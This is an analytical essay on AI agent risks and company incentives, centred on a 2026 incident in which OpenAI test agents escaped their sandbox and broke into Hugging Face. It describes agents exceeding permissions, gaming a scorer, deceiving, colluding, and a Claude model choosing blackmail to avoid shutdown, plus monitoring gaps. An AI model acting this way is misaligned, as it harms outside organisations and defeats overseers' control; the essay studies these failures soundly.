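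Demonstrations make agents look more reliable than they are because the vendor chooses what to show. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a vendor can nearly always record one good run. Buyers learn much more by running the agent many times on their own files, ideally the awkward ones.

Some products that vendors sell as agents aren't agents. Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, calls this "agent washing", and estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones. A chatbot with a new label can't decide on its own to delete a database, so it may be safer than a real agent. But agent washing also makes surveys of companies' agent use less reliable, and a buyer who has had a harmless "agent" for a year may give the next one the same permissions without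 realising how much more it can do.

Consultancies add to the pressure. In a separate article about chief executives, BCG calls those who moved earliest "trailblazers" and others "followers", which leaves no attractive label for one who wants to wait for better evidence. The trailblazers are putting more than half of their companies' 2026 AI investment into agents and are about twice as likely as followers to hand an agent a whole process.

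Contracts can leave the buyer with most of the risk. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to a customer, often to the past year's fees. If the firm in the earlier example pays its vendor $500,000 a year under such a contract, a 2% chance of disaster has an expected cost to the vendor of $10,000 a year, compared with an expected loss of $6 million. The contract alone gives the vendor almost no reason to pay for a safeguard, although its reputation might. The PocketOS deletion shows how this can affect a customer whose founder had trusted a supplier's advertised protections.

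Such a limit doesn't bind people who never signed the contract. For example, Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in. *For big companies seeking ROI from AI, people matter more than models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their insurers faced "mounting legal claims" over rogue agents. If those claims succeed, vendors will bear a larger share of the losses than one would expect from their contracts.

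### The case that companies are too slow

Lichtenberg's article presents the case for moving faster, made by Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI and heads the New York chapter of an association for company directors. He thinks the AI developers may need to slow down but that other companies need to speed up, because their competitors won't wait. He blames the delay partly on a shortage of people who know what they are doing and partly on managers protecting themselves.

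The futurist Amy Webb, whom Kahn interviewed, sees "learned helplessness" in large organisations that buy AI without training anyone to use it well. Kahn also cites an index of how well companies use AI from ServiceNow, which sells AI software. Among the top fifth of companies, 57% were investing in AI training for their staff, compared with 4% of the rest. McManus and Webb both advise companies on new technology for a living, so they benefit if companies feel behind. They may still be right, but the Census Bureau's finding that less than a fifth of American businesses use any AI is evidence against a general rush to adopt it.

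Delay can also hurt people outside the company. If an agent reliably caught dangerous combinations of medicines that doctors had missed, every month of waiting would harm patients. In the earlier example, a firm that refused to deploy the agent even with approvals would give up $200,000 a year in benefits, net of all the harm. Firms will take too little caution if they count only their own share of the damage from disasters, but people who ignore the benefits of agents will recommend too much.

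But McManus's article also has some evidence for the other side. Besides the Ford case, he notes that only 22% of companies in the S&P 500 share index, and 6% in the broader Russell 3000, disclosed that their board oversees AI. In another survey he cites, 65% of public company directors called AI the top issue on their board's agenda. Some boards may oversee AI without disclosing it, but many are plausibly more interested in getting AI than in controlling it.

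These arguments are compatible, because a company can be slow to find good uses for agents and still be careless with the few it has. The 52% of data executives who had delayed or blocked agents they couldn't explain show that people inside companies sometimes say no. But they were mostly worried about explaining decisions, and agents can go wrong in other ways.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release the new version in October. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, OpenAI confirmed that it had called off the release. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that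 the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

OpenAI gave up something valuable when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which is what buyers of agents most want. That strength seems to have been closely connected with the model's misbehaviour. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

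The decision followed several pauses in training. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August while it tightened security. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Each pause delayed OpenAI while competitors carried on, which is good evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure.

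OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. It had just been through one embarrassing break-in, was preparing to sell shares, and was due to send its president to a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. It could expect to bear much more of the damage from another incident than the 20% in the earlier example. It also didn't have to wait long for a replacement. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next model, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November. A company that had to give up its only product for a year might decide differently.

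OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers have it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI chose the tests and set the bar, which it could have lowered. The objection is persuasive even to someone who trusts OpenAI, because a competitor with the same results and less money might have released the model.

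We also can't infer much about ordinary deployers from this case. OpenAI could hold the model back because it had staff whose job was to look for deception and a standard to compare the results with. In Dataiku's 2026 release, only 25% of chief information officers said they could monitor all of their agents in real time. The other 75% might not notice an agent behaving as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra until it had done damage.

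## Whether interests shape the warnings, and whether one crowds out the other

Within two weeks around the start of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, released new flagship models and filed to go public, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026). Many critics conclude that talk of superintelligence is a sales technique, and some add that it distracts from the harm AI does now. But the critics often have interests of their own, such as products to sell or readers to attract.

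### Whether extinction sells

A company could profit in several ways from warning about its own product. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation would seem capable of answering emails. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour reads insiders' warnings as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

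A company may also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate, the law would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue, compared with 20% for a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

If marketing were the main reason for the warnings, we would expect them to have begun once people had something to sell, and people with nothing to sell to be calmer. We would also expect companies to stress the danger most when they are raising money, and investors to pay more because of the warnings.

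The history of the warnings doesn't fit the idea that they serve commercial interests. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that Dario Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The warnings also don't come mainly from people with shares in AI companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe and have no tie to a big AI company. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

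This is strong evidence that sales departments didn't invent the fear, but weaker evidence about how companies use it now. A belief that Amodei held in 2013 can still be convenient in 2026, and executives choose when to repeat it. People who expect AI to be extremely powerful are also more likely to start AI companies, so the same belief could lead someone both to warn about AI and to own shares in an AI company.

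Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, offers a more direct test. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Anthropic admits are a concern inside the company, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This long list of dangers is poor evidence of the sales strategy that critics describe, though it looks like one, because companies have to disclose risks and are better protected if investors they have warned later sue.

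How Anthropic presents the danger is more informative. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about extinction himself, found that the prospectus mentions it only briefly and plays down the danger, and that Anthropic tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. He says the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement. So Anthropic was offering investors power, and apparently didn't expect the danger to help attract them.

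Investors disagree about whether the warnings are good for AI companies. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) explains that some might welcome them because, if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that the attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people fear that the White House will respond by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. These are only a few people's opinions. Comparing share prices before and after prominent warnings would be a better test, but Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November and OpenAI hasn't gone public.

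Warnings can also harm the companies that give them. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists "political backlash" over its position on AI safety as a risk to the business, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect government interest.

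Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed evidence about whether its interests shape its warnings. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic publicly opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. A company that wanted expensive rules to keep out rivals would more likely have done the reverse. But Anthropic also drafted a federal bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), doubted it was better than nothing. That looks more like an attempt to keep the rules light and help write them. Amodei has written that there are risks Anthropic won't take "even if they would make money", but an executive would probably write that whether or not he meant it.

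### Those who leave and those who stay

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best evidence against the marketing claim, because it cost him money. He left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

But he still has shares in OpenAI. He could gain from his own post if extinction warnings raise the value of AI companies in general, or lose if they lead to a pause in development. He was hardly promoting OpenAI, since he accused it of gambling with people's lives. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though people can also give up a fortune because of a mistaken belief.

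Sincerity doesn't make Coxon's claims easier to check, either. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) credits him for forgoing the shares but complains that he produced no documents and named no project that anyone could shut down. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist she quotes, objects that Coxon revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

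Colleagues who stayed and gave similar warnings were in a different position. When Anthropic went public ten weeks after Coxon's post, its employees' options and other awards covered about 2.9 billion shares, worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). Warnings from current employees therefore can't be treated as disinterested. But Evan Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence was unlikely to raise the share price.

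Both groups are also selected for their opinions. The people most alarmed by a company are the most likely to leave it, and those who stay have mostly decided the work is worth doing. Neither group's views can show what a typical expert would think after seeing the same evidence.

### Interests on the other side

People who emphasise today's failures also have interests. Security companies gain when customers fear their own AI agents, especially if the problem seems serious but fixable with software. ServiceNow's verdict on the PocketOS deletion and Kumar and colleagues' incident registry both fit that interest, although anyone can check the quotations behind the registry's records.

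Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and reported that, after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Consultancies can profit from bad news about AI as well as good, because clients whose AI projects disappoint need advice too. Bain's report is therefore not clearly an admission against interest, but Bain's interest can't explain why it reported this finding either.

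Some technology companies gain when people dismiss the risk of extinction, because governments then have less reason to restrict advanced models. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Businesses that use agents may also prefer to hear that superintelligence is a fantasy, since rules against it could make models more expensive or delay them. They don't want rules on their own deployments either, so it suits them best if people take neither danger very seriously. But if a firm's agent deletes customers' data, the firm may be glad to blame a "rogue AI".

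Both the sceptics and the writers who warn about superintelligence have audiences to keep. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, described "rogue AI" as "really just bad software" in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (2026), a newsletter post that only subscribers can read in full. Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook, argues in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* (2026) that the real dangers are errors, the loss of skills among young people and a financial bubble. On the other side, Alexander and Mowshowitz also have newsletters, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell.

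People without an obvious stake disagree, so looking only at them doesn't settle the matter. Many of the academics in the 2024 survey took extinction seriously. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), whose author works at a management school in Tunis, criticises the extinction claims.

### What a motive can show

A motive can make testimony less informative. Suppose someone puts the chance of a danger at 10% and then hears an expert warn about it. A disinterested expert might give that warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives

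0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

An expert who profits from alarm might give the warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. In that case the warning raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 14%. The expert's financial interest makes the warning much weaker evidence, but it is still evidence for the danger, so a critic can't conclude from that interest that the danger is unreal.

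Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. MIRI argues that human raters can't train an AI well once they no longer understand its work, and this is equally true or false whether it comes from a charity or a company selling shares. The experiments in which Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt agent failures can also be judged regardless of who ran them, because other researchers can repeat them.

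Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a company's word for something. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). The company added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks. The admission is fairly easy to believe because it is embarrassing, but the reassurance needs independent checking. A reader who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating its models' power should also suspect it of playing down their faults.

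### Whether people can worry about both

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms usually point to several effects. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

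They find the claim about investment poorly supported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. They have an interest too, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but readers can judge their argument about ChatGPT on its merits.

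Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks distracts individuals from immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

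Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
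| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the change could easily be due to chance after correcting for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it didn't reappear in the larger repeat study. The repeat study's result for impact implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a large fall in concern but not a small one. Participants also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

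The experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage, because people answered questions after reading a few headlines. Participants' main concerns were bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and the article doesn't report any ratings of agents that delete databases or send wrong notices. Talk of extinction might crowd out concern about agents even if it doesn't affect concern about bias, because stories about extinction and stories about agents both involve AI acting on its own.

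### Money, posts and legislators' time

Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". One person can easily follow that advice and rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings can't spend 15 of them on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but treats the warnings' effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

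Even a shift in spending toward extinction research wouldn't prove a distraction from present harms. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and then moves $4 million to extinction research. Work on present harms loses $4 million. But if the warnings lead the foundation to raise its budget to $16 million and split it equally, work on present harms gets $8 million, a loss of only $2 million. If the budget rises to $20 million and is split equally, that work loses nothing. Someone who looked only at shares of the budget would see a distraction in all three cases. Research posts raise the same problem, because someone hired to study superintelligence might otherwise have worked on biased software or left AI research altogether.

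There is some evidence about how legislators spend their time, but it is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the extinction statement and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. A House of Lords committee in Britain considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it couldn't rule out catastrophe. To avoid distraction, it wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which recounts the committee's view, adds that existential risk is largely a concern of wealthy countries and can hide harm elsewhere, such as the damage misinformation has already done in Kenya.

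After Coxon's post, US senators paid some attention to the risk of extinction. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". But present harms were getting political attention at the same time. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved over the summer to pause or restrict new data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices.

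These figures show that the public can be alarmed about extinction and electricity bills at the same time. Careless deployment could still get too little attention, because a campaign against a local data centre doesn't limit what a letting agency's software is allowed to send.

Reach is also a poor measure of how much people have learned. Coxon's post had many times the audience of similar earlier warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Lichtenberg partly attributes the difference to what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

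Campaigners who want the public to act may do better with nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public engagement, whereas hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health made people more concerned. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in effective messages. They published ten months before Coxon's post, and it is still unknown whether the reaction to that post will last.

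### Whether everyday failures hide extreme ones

People who fear superintelligence make the opposite accusation, that constant attention to ordinary failures makes extreme risks look like science fiction. *Big bang, low bar* objects to efforts to push extinction risk aside, including the 2023 Nature editorial and a Washington Post article that quoted people comparing the concern to a religion. Someone who knows AI mainly through stories of deleted databases may well conclude that its failures are small and can be fixed with a backup.

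Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, told Peck that he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about failures like the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. He called this the "more realistic template". His priorities are sensible for an investor, partly because no investment would protect him against extinction. But he would have the same reason to ignore extinction if it were likely, so it would be a mistake to treat his priorities as a forecast.

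Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help test this accusation, because one group read only about immediate harms, but the main text of their article gives estimates only for the existential headlines. The events of 2026 count somewhat against the accusation. Forlini thinks Coxon's warning spread so far partly because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. In that case, a present failure seems to have made the extreme risk easier to believe.

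## Whether today's incidents foreshadow loss of control

Whether the break-in at Hugging Face should make anyone more afraid of superintelligence depends on why it happened. Newport blames a negligent company that was trying to score well on a benchmark. Those who see superintelligence as the main danger blame capable systems that pursued a goal against their makers' intent. Both sides accept most of the same facts, so a useful way to compare their explanations is by what each predicts about better-run companies and more capable models.

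### What happened in July 2026

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to find out how good its models are at hacking and what safeguards they need. The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

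To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without standing instructions to stay within bounds and without a second model to review risky actions before an agent took them, both of which OpenAI's customers can get. OpenAI already monitored many models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, but not in these tests. The remaining safeguards were a sealed-off environment and ordinary security alarms.

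The environment had been leaking since May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents that should be working separately exchange messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices some of this late in the month. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that the run doesn't have to stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. Staff discover that agents had gained administrator control of it, repair it and resume testing. |
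| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and then the public. |

The staff on call in June had a partial excuse, since a hacking test would be expected to set off hacking alarms. The decision to resume testing in July is harder to excuse. Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" to carry on after discovering that agents had compromised the test environment, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise what the agents' messages meant, although another team had seen some of them in May.

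About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the July tests. The attackers among them ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code and some private data. They don't seem to have caused major damage. METR's investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task.

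OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened. The company's main lessons are that no single barrier is enough, that internal tests need the same close monitoring as products, and that staff need clear rules about when to stop a run. OpenAI also wants to train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

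### Whether more care would have prevented it

Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are, and thinks even the mayhem is avoidable. If Newport is right, a company that follows sensible procedures should have few such incidents, however capable its models become.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving agents the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses could reduce their tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold.

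The test was also faulty. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and at least some of those were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent with a solvable task, or one trained to report that its task was broken, would have had much less reason to look for help elsewhere.

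These results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour before testing it on the records of the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. About 12 of the 1,200 agents would still have misbehaved, and in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

Supporters of the superintelligence view acknowledge the carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the episode a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", but says it was also an alignment failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers it more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. This reasonably describes what OpenAI could have fixed most quickly, but it doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did when nothing stopped them.

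Newport's explanation accounts less well for similar incidents at organisations with a reputation for caution. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for safety, then reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of one of its tests.

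Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between the company and an outside firm that built the tests. As a result, the models had internet access even though Anthropic had told them they did not. A wider review later found a fourth case, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four came from tests built by the same firm. Anthropic describes the three original cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

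Newport could reply that all these organisations were careless about testing. That may be true, but the argument becomes true by definition if "well run" only means that a company hasn't had an incident yet. The evidence better fits a weaker version of his prediction, in which care makes such incidents rarer and smaller, but even careful organisations make mistakes, and the outcome then depends on what the model does.

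Newport plays down the model's part in another essay, *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*. ExploitGym had reported that agents often broke into a program through a different weakness from the one provided. Newport takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable, not of "some rogue intelligence". But behaviour can be hard to foresee and still be directed at a goal. In July hundreds of agents turned to the same target and tried one approach after another. MIRI's definition of a goal-oriented system requires only that kind of persistence.

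### Whether more capable models behave worse

On the superintelligence view, good management can only delay loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough if models keep improving. Developers would have to fix the training that produces this behaviour, and he thinks nobody knows how.

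OpenAI's investigation gives this some support. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly explored systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is a real case of the problem with the customer-satisfaction button, where training rewards a high score however the agent gets it.

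Greater capability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The two models were of similar size, but about 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have run many more agents on the research model. Agents that spent more effort on a task were also more likely to join the others. If persistence is the main cause, developers have some choice about how much risk to accept, but buyers want persistent agents for long jobs.

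Anthropic's three incidents suggest that newer models don't always behave worse. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

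A later test found a much larger improvement. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A simple version of the superintelligence view, in which every gain in ability makes models harder to keep within limits, doesn't predict such a drop in the more capable model.

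But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in a separate UK government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

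If a model acts the same whether or not it suspects a test, its true rate of exceeding its limits is the 3.1% measured across all scenarios. Suppose instead that it never exceeds its limits when it suspects a test. Its rate when unsuspecting would then be 6.2% if it suspects a test in half the scenarios, and about 78% if it suspects one in 96% of them. The 96% comes from a different test, so 78% is not an estimate of the true rate.

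An older experiment shows that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in charge of email at an invented company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In a version that asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

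The researchers wrote this experiment's story to leave the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail, though people still cite it as evidence that AI will fight for its survival. It shows that a 2025 model could choose blackmail under those conditions, but it provides very little evidence of how often any agent would do so at work, and several generations of models have come out since.

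A model that behaves well only when it suspects an alignment test is a problem, but suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. A model may attack real companies because it thinks they are part of the test. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Mythos 5 wrote that one of its actions would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and went ahead because it had decided that the internet was fake.

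### Overreach or a lasting aim

An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task is overreaching. One with a lasting aim to gain power would collect access and resist correction whatever its task. If the letting agency's agent uses a manager's password to send one urgent notice, it is overreaching. It may have a lasting aim if it also keeps a hidden copy of the password for later and does the same in its next job. The two cases look identical on the first day, so investigators need to know what agents do when the task is over or no longer explains their behaviour.

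By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's safety reports on its models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24, so at least 13, happened in real use. The collection leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as the blackmail experiment.

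In 25 of the 44 cases the agent also deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. The collection can't show how common overreach is, because METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating attempts in its own tests and otherwise relied on what companies had noticed and chosen to share. But most of the cases are what one would expect from agents trying too hard to finish a job.

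The Hugging Face agents were also trying to finish a job. They worked out early how to produce the text that the test required, but believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the agents could have stopped days earlier and received full marks. A system seeking power would have had less reason to care so much about the scorer.

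Wijk and colleagues also used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared systems. Only three agents lacked the first motive, so at least 63 of the 66 had both.

| Sign of a lasting aim to gain power | Evidence from July |
|---|---|
| Agents seek access beyond what their task needs | Yes, but nearly always alongside an interest in the scorer |
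| Agents try to deceive people | Rarely. They mostly tried to fool the automated scorer |
| Agents fight to keep their access | When Hugging Face cut them off, some noted the fact and waited |
| The aim outlasts the task | Not shown, though some agents left notes and tools for others |

The first row should worry people most. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and information because it might be useful to the group. Some risked failing their own task to help the others. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, wrote that agents "sacrificed themselves", and Haldar objects that such language makes them sound too human. He has a point, but some of this behavior is new even when described plainly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training on tasks may produce several goals at once, including a general goal of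 gaining capabilities that make success more likely. That would be an early form of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom described.

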